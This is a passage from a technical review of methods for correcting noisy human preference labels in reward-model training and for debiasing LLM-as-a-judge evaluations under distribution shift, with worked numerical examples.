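If $\hat\mu$ is 0.1 and $\hat\nu$ is 0.3, a recorded 1 becomes 1.17 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.5. Neither is a possible label, but the corrected labels average to the true label if the estimated rates are right. A true 1 is recorded correctly 90% of the time, so its corrected label averages $0.9 \times 1.17 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 1$. By the same calculation, the corrected label for a true 0 averages 0.

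To improve the guesses, CleanRM matches the corrected labels to the clean set by optimal transport, which finds the way to move one collection of points onto another with the smallest total distance. As in SelectiveRM, the distance between two points is small if their texts have similar embeddings and their labels agree. Unlike SelectiveRM, which could leave suspicious labels unmatched, CleanRM has to match every label. The network then adjusts its flip rates to reduce the total distance, so that the corrected labels come to resemble the clean labels of similar texts.

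For example, suppose that on a certain kind of text, 80% of the clean labels are positive but only 60% of the recorded ones are. Flip rates of $\mu = 0.25$ and $\nu = 0$ would explain this, since $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$, but so would $\mu = 0.3$ and $\nu = 0.2$. Pan and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true rates, but to do so they assume that the corrected labels come to match the clean ones for true positives and true negatives separately, a stronger condition than matching the overall shares. Training does not depend on which pair of rates is correct, because both turn the recorded 60% into 80%. In effect, the method adjusts the large set's share of positive labels to match the clean set's.

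The last step trains the reward model. Let $\ell_1$ be its loss on a text if the label is 1, and $\ell_0$ the loss if the label is 0. CleanRM replaces them with

$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}, \qquad \tilde\ell_0 = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0 - \nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu},$$

where $\mu$ and $\nu$ depend on the text. If both always equal the same $\varepsilon$, this is robust DPO's correction applied to single responses. The paper's main theorem is that the corrected loss, like robust DPO's, is unbiased: averaged over the random flips, it equals the loss on the true preference. The theorem requires $\mu(x) + \nu(x) < 1$ for every text, and it requires the flip rates in the formula to be the true ones. The second condition is the demanding one. If 60% of people really approve of a kind of response and nobody misclicks, but the network estimates $\mu = 0.25$, training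 proceeds as if 80% approved.

### CleanRM's results on artificial noise

The researchers tested CleanRM on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. They turned each dataset's scores into binary labels, kept 5% of the training data clean, and flipped labels in the rest with probabilities that depended on another reward model's predictions. The table gives the resulting reward models' $R^2$ on unflipped test labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average label. TrainRef is the strongest of the competing methods.

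| Method | Uses clean labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Gold Loss Correction | Yes | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| CleanRM with one global flip rate | Yes | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | Yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | Yes | **0.343** | **0.483** | **0.803** |

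Estimating separate rates for each text accounts for most of the improvement, which makes sense because the artificial errors also varied from text to text. However, at least one other method had a lower mean absolute error than CleanRM on every dataset. The improvement carried over to language models trained with the rewards. For a Qwen model, an LLM judge rated 79.4% of responses to adversarial prompts safe with CleanRM, compared with 66.5% without correction and 74.9% with TrainRef.

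On HelpSteer, SelectiveRM, which uses no clean labels, beat seven of the eight competing methods that had them, so clean labels alone did not guarantee an advantage. The comparison also lacks a reward model trained only on the clean 5%, which makes it hard to tell how much the corrected labels add. That 5% is roughly 1,800 labels on HelpSteer, and such a small set might already produce much of the improvement because all the methods start from an existing reward model.

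A bigger limitation is that the clean set comes from the same dataset as the labels it corrects. Apart from chance variation, the two sets therefore differ only in the label flips that the researchers added, not in the prompts, the responses, or the people or models that rated them. The appendix varies the size of the clean set and the noise rate, but it does not test clean labels that come from different people or prompts. In practice, a developer who pays experts to check labels creates this kind of mismatch between the two sets.

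CleanRM also assumes that each text has one true preference. In an example from the paper, one response to someone in difficulty offers practical help and another offers empathy. Pan and colleagues accept that both are reasonable and that some annotators will prefer the empathetic one, but they still call the practical response the true preference. The choices of people who value empathy more therefore count as noise.

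### Reweighting labels to fit the clean set

Another family of methods keeps the recorded labels and changes how much each one counts. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) applies this to DPO with two nested problems. The inner problem trains the model on weighted labels, and the outer problem chooses the weights so that the trained model fits the clean set. If 60% of recorded labels favour response A but 80% of clean ones do, labels for A should count about 2.7 times as much as labels for B, because

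$$\frac{2.67 \times 0.6}{2.67 \times 0.6 + 0.4} \approx 0.8.$$

The paper proves that the best weights give exactly the model that DPO would learn from clean data. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can fit every pair separately, and a clean set with the correct preference probabilities. If the clean set's probabilities are wrong, the same calculation reproduces them anyway. For instance, if 30% of clean labels favoured A, the weights would turn the recorded 60% majority for A into a 30% minority.

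### Errors that need not be random

All these methods rely on errors following a regular pattern, such as a flip rate that depends on the text. A more cautious approach, adversarial contamination, does not treat the whole dataset as i.i.d. and assumes that part of it may be corrupted in any way. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) defines this for preference data. An attacker inspects $N$ comparisons and can change the responses and labels in up to $\varepsilon N$ of them at will. Other papers limit the attacker more. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the attacker can only flip labels, after seeing each one and within a fixed budget. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) assumes that a fixed share of examples, below one half, is flipped, with no attacker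 choosing which ones.

A guarantee that holds against the worst changes an attacker could make also covers systematic disagreement without an attacker, such as among annotators who share an employer, a habit or a political outlook. But covering the worst case makes the guarantee weaker. According to *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), earlier guarantees for RLHF allow a loss of performance that grows with the square root of the corrupted share, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Quadrupling that share from 1% to 4% doubles the allowed loss, and a dissenting group of 40% would make it more than six times as large as at 1%. Such guarantees are therefore most useful when only a few labels are bad, and they still assume that the reliable part of the data has a single answer worth recovering.

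### A short list when most data are unreliable

If the reliable share $\alpha$ is one half or less, even a perfect algorithm may be unable to find the right answer. We can represent each annotator as a point whose coordinates describe their tastes, such as how much they like long answers. If half the points cluster around one average and half around another, we can't tell from these data which cluster is reliable. But the data still rule out nearly every other average.

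Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, study two forms of learning from unreliable data. In list-decodable learning, an idea they take from earlier work, the algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which must be close to the truth. In semi-verified learning, which they introduce, the algorithm also receives a few verified data points from the reliable distribution and returns one answer. Solving the first problem largely solves the second, since about $\log m$ verified points should be enough to choose from a list of $m$ answers.

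One of their main results concerns the average of a distribution with $d$ dimensions. Suppose that $\alpha n$ of $n$ data points are independent draws from a distribution with mean $\mu$, whose standard deviation is at most $\sigma$ in every direction. The other points can be anything, even the choices of an adversary who has seen the reliable ones. If $n \ge d/\alpha$, an efficient algorithm can, with high probability, return $m = O(1/\alpha)$ candidates $\hat\mu_1, \dots, \hat\mu_m$ such that

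$$\min_{j}\, \lVert \hat\mu_j - \mu \rVert \le O\!\left(\sigma \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}}\right).$$

The list is short because each candidate needs support from roughly a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, and only about $1/\alpha$ groups of that size can fit. If $\alpha$ is at least 0.51, one candidate is enough. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, the best candidate is within about $2.5\sigma$ of the truth, up to an unspecified constant factor, so the list is informative only if the groups are further apart than that.

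This result doesn't carry over directly to reward models. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression. For a simple classification problem with logistic loss, Charikar and colleagues call their general bound "essentially vacuous". A model that gives every answer a 50% chance would satisfy it.

A longer list can make the best candidate more accurate. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, prove that if the reliable points follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a list of

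$$L = \exp\!\left(O\!\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\epsilon^2}\right)\right)$$

candidates can contain one within any chosen distance $\epsilon$ of the truth, and that no method can do it with a substantially shorter list. Choosing from the list takes a number of verified points proportional to $\log L/\epsilon^2$. Halving the error therefore takes about 16 times as many verified points, but the number does not depend on the dimension, which is where the large set helps most. However, the large set may itself have to be enormous, since its required size grows as a power of the dimension, and that power rises with the accuracy.

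### Finding the reliable people in a crowd

When annotators each give several labels, the labels also show who tends to agree with whom. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers a manager who wants to find the best items in a large collection. At least a share $\alpha$ of the raters agree with the manager on average and make independent errors, while the others may collude. Reliable raters give similar ratings, so they form one large cluster. At most $1/\alpha$ clusters can be that large, and the manager rates a few items personally to learn which to trust.

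The number of ratings each person must give, including the manager, doesn't grow with the number of raters and items, but it can still be impractically large. To select the best tenth of the items with an average quality within 0.1 of the optimum, when 30% of raters are reliable, the formula gives 3.7 million ratings per rater before constant factors. The researchers think this part of their bound can probably be improved. The manager's own ratings are necessary because, if fewer than half of the raters are reliable, dishonest raters could copy the reliable ones' behaviour exactly but shuffle the items, and only an outside judgement would reveal which group to believe.

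Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, apply this idea directly to groups with different preferences. Their example is a market research dataset in which some customers are students but nobody recorded which ones. A company that wants to know what students like can hire a few to judge a small random sample of products, then recover their views on nearly all the others from the old dataset. Each customer judges $r$ random products with a yes or no, and a student's answer departs from the students' common view with probability $p$. The method works if the share of students satisfies

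$$\alpha > \frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}.$$

If each customer makes ten judgements without errors, only one customer in 1,024 needs to be a student. With a 10% error rate, one in 357 does. If the share of students is below this threshold, the other customers could answer in a way that makes every pattern of answers equally common, and the dataset would contain no information.

Suppose each reviewer judges two items, and all the items are long chatbot answers. Of the reviewers, 60% like long answers and always say yes, while 40% dislike them and always say no. For any two items, 60% of the people who judge both say yes twice and 40% say no twice. If the group of interest makes up more than a quarter of reviewers, its true pair of judgements must appear more than a quarter of the time. This rules out every mixed pair, so either all the answers are good or all of them are bad by that group's standards,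 and one verified judgement is enough to tell which. With only one label per reviewer, every item would have a 60–40 split, and the method could not recover the minority's views.

The number of verified judgements does not depend on the number of items, but the number of reviewers must grow roughly as $n^r$ for $n$ items. With 1,000 items, that is about a million reviewers for $r = 2$ and a billion for $r = 3$.

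The algorithm in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) needs far fewer labels because it learns a rule that also applies to new items. Unreliable workers alone can form a majority only up to a certain size, so any larger majority must be right. When the majority is smaller, the algorithm can ask a trusted source and remove the workers who answered wrongly. It needs only a constant number of such questions, and one version also uses comparisons between two items. But the reliable workers must have an error rate below $\alpha/16$ on every item. If they make up 30% of the crowd ($\alpha = 0.3$), that is less than 2%, while inconsistency in other language tasks suggested an error rate of about 15%.

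### Whose labels count as clean?

When groups disagree, whoever supplies the clean set decides whose view counts as true. In the example with long answers, if the verified judgement comes from someone who likes long answers, the method labels every answer good and 40% of reviewers unreliable. If it comes from someone who dislikes them, the method labels every answer bad and 60% of reviewers unreliable. The large dataset and the guarantees are the same in both cases.

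This is acceptable for questions of fact. Zeng and Shen mention a survey in which more than 60% of respondents wrongly believed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Checking a map should outweigh all of their answers. No such check exists for the choice between practical help and empathy, and hiring experts doesn't provide one, since MultiPref's experts disagreed with each other on half of their comparisons.

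Drawing the clean set from everyone might seem fairer, and with CleanRM it can work. If 60% of people approve of a kind of response in both sets, flip rates of zero fit perfectly and CleanRM corrects nothing. But if the developer makes the clean labels by majority vote, which is one way to use the repeated annotation that Pan and colleagues suggest, the clean set exaggerates the majority's share. With five random people per item, 60% approval becomes a 68% chance of a positive clean label, and with 25 people it becomes 85%. CleanRM would then treat some of the minority's labels in the large set as errors.

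Methods that pick one explanation from a list cannot return a mixture. With nine verified judgements from random members of the 60–40 population, the majority's explanation fits better 73% of the time, and with more judgements it almost always fits better. The guarantees don't cover this case, since they require all verified judgements to come from the same reliable distribution.

Clean labels also cannot determine how to weigh the groups' interests against one another. Shirali and colleagues' impossibility result for average welfare holds even when labels record everyone's choices correctly, so it would also apply to a clean set of anonymous labels from the same people.

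Meister and Valiant's method suggests that a developer could hire a few people from each of several groups and use each group's clean labels separately to recover its preferences from the same mixed dataset. This requires several labels per person, very large datasets and groups whose members mostly agree. The developer would also have to name the groups in advance, so the choice of whose views to recover would at least be explicit.

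## Does the clean set match the people and prompts in deployment?

In the tests of CleanRM, the clean labels came from the same dataset as the labels they corrected. Developers of real systems rarely have such a close match. The consequences are easiest to see in LLM-judge evaluation, where a language model grades many responses and developers use a small clean set of human labels to estimate and correct for its errors. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) writes that such corrections assume that the clean items come from the same distribution as the items in deployment, and that neither the judge nor the population of human raters changes after the labelling. Morandi considers such a change the main way these corrections fail in production.

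### How clean sets come to differ from deployment

Experts often label the clean set in place of users. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, compares its authors' own careful labels with the majority view of paid crowdworkers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62 on whether a response leaked information and 0.39 on whether it omitted something. The comparison covers only 30 test items, but it shows how much a clean set can depend on who labels it. In MultiPref, LLM judges agreed less often with experts than with crowdworkers, so Jha measured their agreement with each group separately.

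Clean sets can also favour clear-cut items. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots react when users contradict them, two experts labelled the same 100 responses. Where the experts agreed, an LLM judge matched them 84% to 96% of the time on most questions, but only 44.9% of the time on one question with four options. This is a sensible way to check whether a judge can apply a set of definitions, but it gives little information about disputed items. If users are evenly split on an item, any judge agrees with a randomly chosen user half the time. If four items in ten are evenly split, a judge that is right on 95% of the clear items therefore agrees with users only 77% of the time overall.

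Some projects keep the disputed items and settle them by a protocol. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbots, annotators first labelled responses on their own. They then revisited only the cases where they disagreed with the LLM judge, read its label and reasoning, and decided whether its label was acceptable. They often accepted it. The researchers use this second round only to describe ambiguous cases and warn against treating it as an independent measure of agreement. If a developer used it to produce clean labels, every changed label would move towards the judge's, because annotators don't recheck the cases where they already agreed with the judge.

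Even a representative clean set can go out of date. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that human labels are expensive, so developers collect clean sets in advance and keep them fixed while new data keep arriving. After collecting the clean set, the developer may train the model further, so that the judge grades responses unlike those in the set.

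### Two ways to correct a judge

Call a response correct if people accept it, and let $\theta$ be the share of correct responses in deployment. The judge's sensitivity $q_1$ is the probability that it approves a correct response, and its specificity $q_0$ is the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. The judge therefore approves a share

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

of all responses. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and was originally a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

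$$\hat\theta_{\text{RG}} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

The developer estimates $q_1$ and $q_0$ from the clean set and $p$ from the judge's verdicts in deployment. If both error rates equal $\varepsilon$, the formula is the same one robust DPO uses to recover the clean share of preferences from the recorded share.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average instead of modelling its errors. If $p_c$ is the share of the clean set that the judge approves and $\theta_c$ is the share that people accept, the estimate is

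$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = p - (p_c - \theta_c).$$

For example, if the judge's approval rate on the clean set is 10 points too high, PPI subtracts 10 points from its approval rate in deployment. A refined version, PPI++, uses $\theta_c + \lambda(p - p_c)$ and chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Ordinary PPI sets $\lambda = 1$.

When the clean set is a random subset of the deployment data, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI's variance is strictly smaller in large samples. Suppose 80% of responses are correct, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the developer has 200 clean human labels and practically unlimited judge verdicts. By their formulas, the 95% margin of error is 4.5 percentage points for PPI++, 5.2 for PPI and 7.8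 for Rogan–Gladen. Averaging the 200 human labels and ignoring the judge gives a margin of 5.5 points, so in this example adding the judge's verdicts through Rogan–Gladen makes the estimate less precise.

Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen, but they find that when the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for it to beat human labels alone. Even then, it does so only in a range of $\theta$ around one half. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

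### Which correction survives which shift?

The argument for Rogan–Gladen is that it can still work when the share of correct responses in the clean set differs from the share in deployment. The shares often differ because a developer needs enough correct and incorrect examples to measure both kinds of error. Lee and colleagues recommend choosing the number of each deliberately. For the judge above, their rule would put about 134 correct and 66 incorrect responses in a clean set of 200, although 80% are correct in deployment.

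Suppose half of the clean set is correct. In deployment, the judge approves

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.78.$$

Rogan–Gladen corrects this to $(0.78 + 0.7 - 1)/0.6 = 0.80$, which is the true value. On the clean set, the judge approves $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.60$ when only 0.50 is correct, so PPI subtracts 0.10 and returns 0.68. That is much worse than the raw 0.78, because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel in deployment but don't in the clean set. PPI++ is pulled even further towards the clean set and gives 0.61. The more precise a correction was in the matched case, the larger its error is here.

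Now suppose another product's users also accept 80% of the responses they see, but their standards differ from those behind the clean labels. For example, they like brief answers, which the judge often rejects. The judge's sensitivity relative to these users is only 0.8, while its specificity is still 0.7. The judge approves $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.70$ of responses, and Rogan–Gladen, still using the old sensitivity of 0.9, gives $(0.70 + 0.7 - 1)/0.6 = 0.67$. The correction therefore increases the error from 0.10 to about 0.13. Collecting more clean labels based on the old standards would make the developer more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

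Rogan–Gladen can also fail when nobody's standards have changed. Suppose a developer uses the judge to filter responses like those in the clean set, until the judge approves 90% of what users see. In the clean set, 75% of approved responses and 12.5% of rejected ones are correct. Filtering by verdict leaves these rates unchanged, so the true share of correct responses is $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.125 = 0.69$. But Rogan–Gladen gives $(0.90 + 0.7 - 1)/0.6 = 1.00$. The filter has removed many correct responses that the judge rejects, which raises sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.98, and even more incorrect ones, which cuts specificity from 0.7 to 0.28.

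| Method | What has to stay the same | More correct responses (truth 0.80) | Different users (truth 0.80) | Filtering by the judge (truth 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | Nothing, but its errors must cancel | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Clean labels alone | Share of correct responses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PPI | The judge's average error | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| PPI++ | Share correct among approved and among rejected responses | 0.61 | 0.56 | **0.69** |
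| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | **0.80** | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Lee and colleagues compare nearly the same estimators and conclude that only Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased when the share of correct responses changes. This holds for the first shift in the table, where the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They acknowledge that response length, style or prompt type could change both rates, and suggest estimating the rates separately for, say, short and long responses. That helps if the judge treats short and long responses differently, but it can't correct for clean labels from people whose standards differ from those of the people in deployment.

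In their simulation, the clean set's share of correct responses varied from 25% to 75% while the test set's stayed at 50%, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased. The simulation kept sensitivity and specificity fixed, so it illustrates the theorem without testing its assumption. They also ran an experiment on real votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the clean set in each trial was a random tenth of the votes, so it came from the same users, prompts and models as the rest.

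They also assume that people agree about each response, or that some protocol has already settled their disagreements. The protocol affects what the corrected number means. Suppose half of all responses satisfy everyone, 30% satisfy six users in ten, and 20% satisfy nobody. If a majority vote settles each label, 80% of responses count as correct, and a perfect correction returns 0.80. But on average, users are satisfied with only $0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 68\%$ of responses. Lee and colleagues say that when annotators disagree systematically, the target may have to be a distribution over human judgements, but they leave this to future work.

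### Checking the correction on each new model

Developers often want to use one clean set for several models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that even moderate differences in a judge's error rates between models distort the results, especially comparisons between models. For example, two models might each be correct 70% of the time, with a clean set that gives the usual sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7. The first model writes tersely, and the judge's sensitivity for it is actually 0.85. The second is verbose, and the judge's specificity for it is actually 0.6. The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates their accuracy at 0.64 and 0.75. Each estimate is off by at most six points, but the errors go in opposite directions, so two equally good models appear to be 11 points apart.

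Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose checking the correction each time. Their method (CJE) first fits a curve $f$ that converts the judge's score $S$ into the expected trusted label $Y$, using labelled responses from a base model. The curve can also take account of response length, because judges often favour longer answers. The developer then scores a new model's responses with the judge, converts the scores and averages them. Before trusting this average, the developer collects trusted labels for 50 to 200 of the new model's responses and tests whether

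$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[Y - f(S)\big] = 0.$$

If the average difference in this transport test is clearly not zero, the developer should either refit the curve with labels from the new model or not report an absolute score.

The researchers tried it on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, fitting the curve to responses from the base model, Llama 3.3 70B. The curve passed the test for a second run of the same model, for a larger Llama model and for the base model with a different system prompt. It failed for a version they had told to write poor and confusing answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trusted scores for those answers averaged 0.31 lower than the converted ones. All the models had answered the same prompts, so a check for prompt shift would have found nothing.

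But a model that gives bad answers on purpose is easy to catch. In a more realistic case, GPT-4o-mini graded its own solutions to small programming tasks, and the test showed that it overrated them by 0.065. Whether the test catches an error of this size depends on the number of labels. In the earlier case where PPI gave 0.68 instead of 0.80, 100 fresh labels would reveal the 12-point error about nine times in ten, but they would reveal a five-point error only about a quarter of the time. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the correction is accurate to within a few points.

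An average error of zero can also hide errors that cancel. If the curve underrates responses by 10 points for 60% of users and overrates them by 15 points for the other 40%, it will usually pass the test. Landesberg and Narayan call the test necessary but not sufficient for this reason, and recommend repeating it for each subgroup. Testing each subgroup requires knowing who belongs to which group and collecting enough labels from each.

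CJE's correction has the same weakness as PPI. Landesberg and Narayan compared it with Rogan–Gladen on 9,999 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, in which the first response won about half the time. When they changed the first response's share of wins in the clean set to 30%, CJE's estimate was 0.14 too low, and at 70% it was 0.14 too high. Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below 0.007. When the clean set's share matched the overall share, CJE was far more precise, with a typical error of 0.009 compared with 0.032 for Rogan–Gladen. This is partly because CJE uses the judge's full score, while Rogan–Gladen reduces the score to a yes or no.

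In the main experiment, the trusted labels came from GPT-5, and the cheap judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller model from the same company. The test could therefore detect when the cheap judge stopped matching GPT-5, but not when both differed from users. If both models overrate long answers to the same degree, the average difference is zero and the test passes. According to the paper, human raters would normally supply the trusted labels in practice, and the choice of whom to trust is a governance question outside its scope. Morandi likewise uses GPT-4 scores in place of human ratings. No humans supplied the reference labels in either experiment, so neither could include a change in the human population.

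### How many labels, from how many people?

A clean set has to be large as well as representative. For a share $\theta$ and $n$ independent labels, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$. If 60% of people prefer a response, the margin is about 10 points with 100 labels and 3 points with about 1,000. Rogan–Gladen requires more labels because it estimates two error rates and then divides by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which magnifies any estimation error. In the example with 80% correct responses, a 3-point margin requires about 1,350 clean labels with Rogan–Gladen and about 680 with human labels alone.

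These numbers hold only if the labels are independent, but a clean set often comes from a few people who each label many items. If ten people give 100 labels each and the correlation between two labels from the same person is 0.1, the design effect is $1 + 99 \times 0.1 = 10.9$. The 1,000 labels are then only as informative as about 92 independent ones, and the margin of error returns to 10 points. The table shows other ways to collect 1,000 labels with the same correlation.

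| People | Labels per person | Equivalent independent labels | Margin of error for a 60% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3 points |
| 100 | 10 | 526 | 4 points |
| 10 | 100 | 92 | 10 points |
| 2 | 500 | 20 | 22 points |

Asking the same ten people for more labels barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent labels never exceeds $10/0.1 = 100$, however many they give. The correlation of 0.1 is illustrative, and in the earlier example about answer length it was 0.64. When estimating a judge's sensitivity, the relevant correlation depends on how much people differ in their agreement with the judge, which may be less than they differ in their preferences.

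The same arithmetic applies to the transport test, where 100 labels from two people would be about as informative as 17 independent labels. It also limits how precisely a clean set can measure small groups. If a group makes up a tenth of users, a random sample of 1,000 people includes about 100 of its members, and the margin of error for that group is again 10 points. Reducing it to 3 points would take a random sample of about 10,000 people, unless the developer recruits from the group directly.

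A small sample of users from deployment can give a more accurate estimate than a large sample of other people. For users who like brief answers, Rogan–Gladen was 13 points off even with the judge's exact old error rates. An estimate that didn't use the judge at all, only 100 labels from randomly chosen users who each rated a different random response from deployment, would typically be off by about 4 points.

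### Which mismatches can a developer detect without new labels?

A change in the judge is the easiest to detect. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, sets aside a fixed group of items with human labels and has the current judge regrade them repeatedly. Since the items and their labels never change, only a change in the judge can systematically widen or narrow the gap between its grades and the labels. In one test, the judge was replaced with another version without notice, and the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new grade is much less reliable, and raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on data where nothing had changed.

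A developer can also compare the prompts and responses in deployment with those in the clean set by embedding, length or topic, and compare the shares of different user groups if the data record them. These comparisons show that something has changed, but not whether the change affects the correction. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies LLM judges across subject areas, giving some clean items more weight can correct for a shift in prompts only if people judge a given item the same way as before and the clean set contains every kind of item that occurs in deployment. Comparing texts can't confirm the first condition, because it concerns human judgement. The paper adds that one failed attempt at reweighting doesn't prove that people's judgements have changed, since the weights may be wrong.

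Sometimes the judge's approval rate is impossible under the old error rates. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the judge should approve between 30% and 90% of responses, whatever their quality. If it approves 95%, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 108%. Unless this is due to chance variation, at least one error rate has changed. Lee and colleagues cut their confidence intervals off at 0 and 1, so it helps to check the formula's untruncated result first.

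Within the possible range, the judge's verdicts cannot reveal a preference shift. In the earlier deployment example, users accept 80% of responses and the judge approves 78%. If users grow tired of long answers and start rejecting one in eight of the responses they used to accept, the true share falls to 70%. Suppose the judge approves all of the newly rejected responses. The prompts, the responses and the judge's verdicts are the same as before, so Rogan–Gladen still gives 80% and PPI still gives 68%. Li's fixed items don't help either, because their labels record what people thought earlier. The same problem affects conformal prediction, which uses a clean set to decide how many possible labels a prediction must include. Detecting the change requires new judgements from current users.

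Developers can make such judgements more useful by recording how they select items. If a clear item has a 50% chance of getting a human label and a disputed one has a 10% chance, weights of 2 and 10 restore the original proportions. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, use weights of this kind for public leaderboards, which use earlier votes to choose the next pair of models to compare. Their method assumes that the distribution of prompts stays fixed and that every comparison has some chance of being selected. Weighting therefore can't correct a clean set that drops all disputed items, because those items have no chance of selection. The researchers prove that unless the judge is perfect, a leaderboard must keep collecting some human votes on randomly chosen pairs to keep its error bars valid.

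## How much of a guarantee survives a shift, and which need less than i.i.d. data?

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about the next individual comparison, whereas corrections such as PPI estimate one average for a whole deployment. It returns a set of possible labels that contains the person's actual choice with a probability the developer picks in advance, such as 90%. The guarantee only requires the calibration set (the clean labels that tune the method) and the new comparison to be exchangeable. It holds regardless of how people choose or how good the judge is.

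### From 99 labels to a 90% guarantee

Suppose a judge gives each response in a pair a probability of being the one a person prefers. The most common version of the method, split conformal prediction, turns these probabilities into sets in four steps:

1. Collect people's choices on 99 comparisons that played no part in training the judge.
2. Score each comparison by one minus the probability that the judge gave to the chosen response, so an unexpected choice gets a high score.
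3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. With $n$ comparisons and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, it is the score in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
4. For a new comparison, score both possible labels and keep each one whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, a label stays in the set when the judge gives it a probability of at least 30%. An 80–20 verdict then produces the set {A}, and a 60–40 verdict produces {A, B}, which rules nothing out.

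*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) briefly sets out the proof, which relies on ranks. The proof ranks the new comparison's score, computed for the label the person will actually choose, together with the other 99. If all 100 comparisons are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It falls within the threshold exactly when it is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise this probability, and for other values of $n$ the rounding makes it at least $1-\alpha$. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 labels, the coverage from one particular set typically lies between 87% and 93%.

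Systematic disagreement doesn't invalidate the proof, as long as a new, randomly chosen person judges each comparison in both calibration and deployment. But it makes the prediction sets less useful. If people split 60–40 on every comparison, a set with one label contains the choice of at most 60% of them, so at least three quarters of the sets must contain both labels to reach 90% coverage. The proof fails if a few annotators supply all the calibration labels, because a new user is not exchangeable with them.

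### Limiting other kinds of error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method from missed labels to other losses. For example, an assistant drafts ten replies and shows the user a shortlist, and the loss is the share of acceptable replies that the shortlist leaves out. A number $\lambda$ sets how many replies to keep, so raising it can never increase the loss. Let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the average loss over $n$ calibration users and $B$ the largest possible loss. The developer picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

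$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 199 users, $B = 1$ and a target of 10%, the average loss in calibration must not exceed 9.5%.

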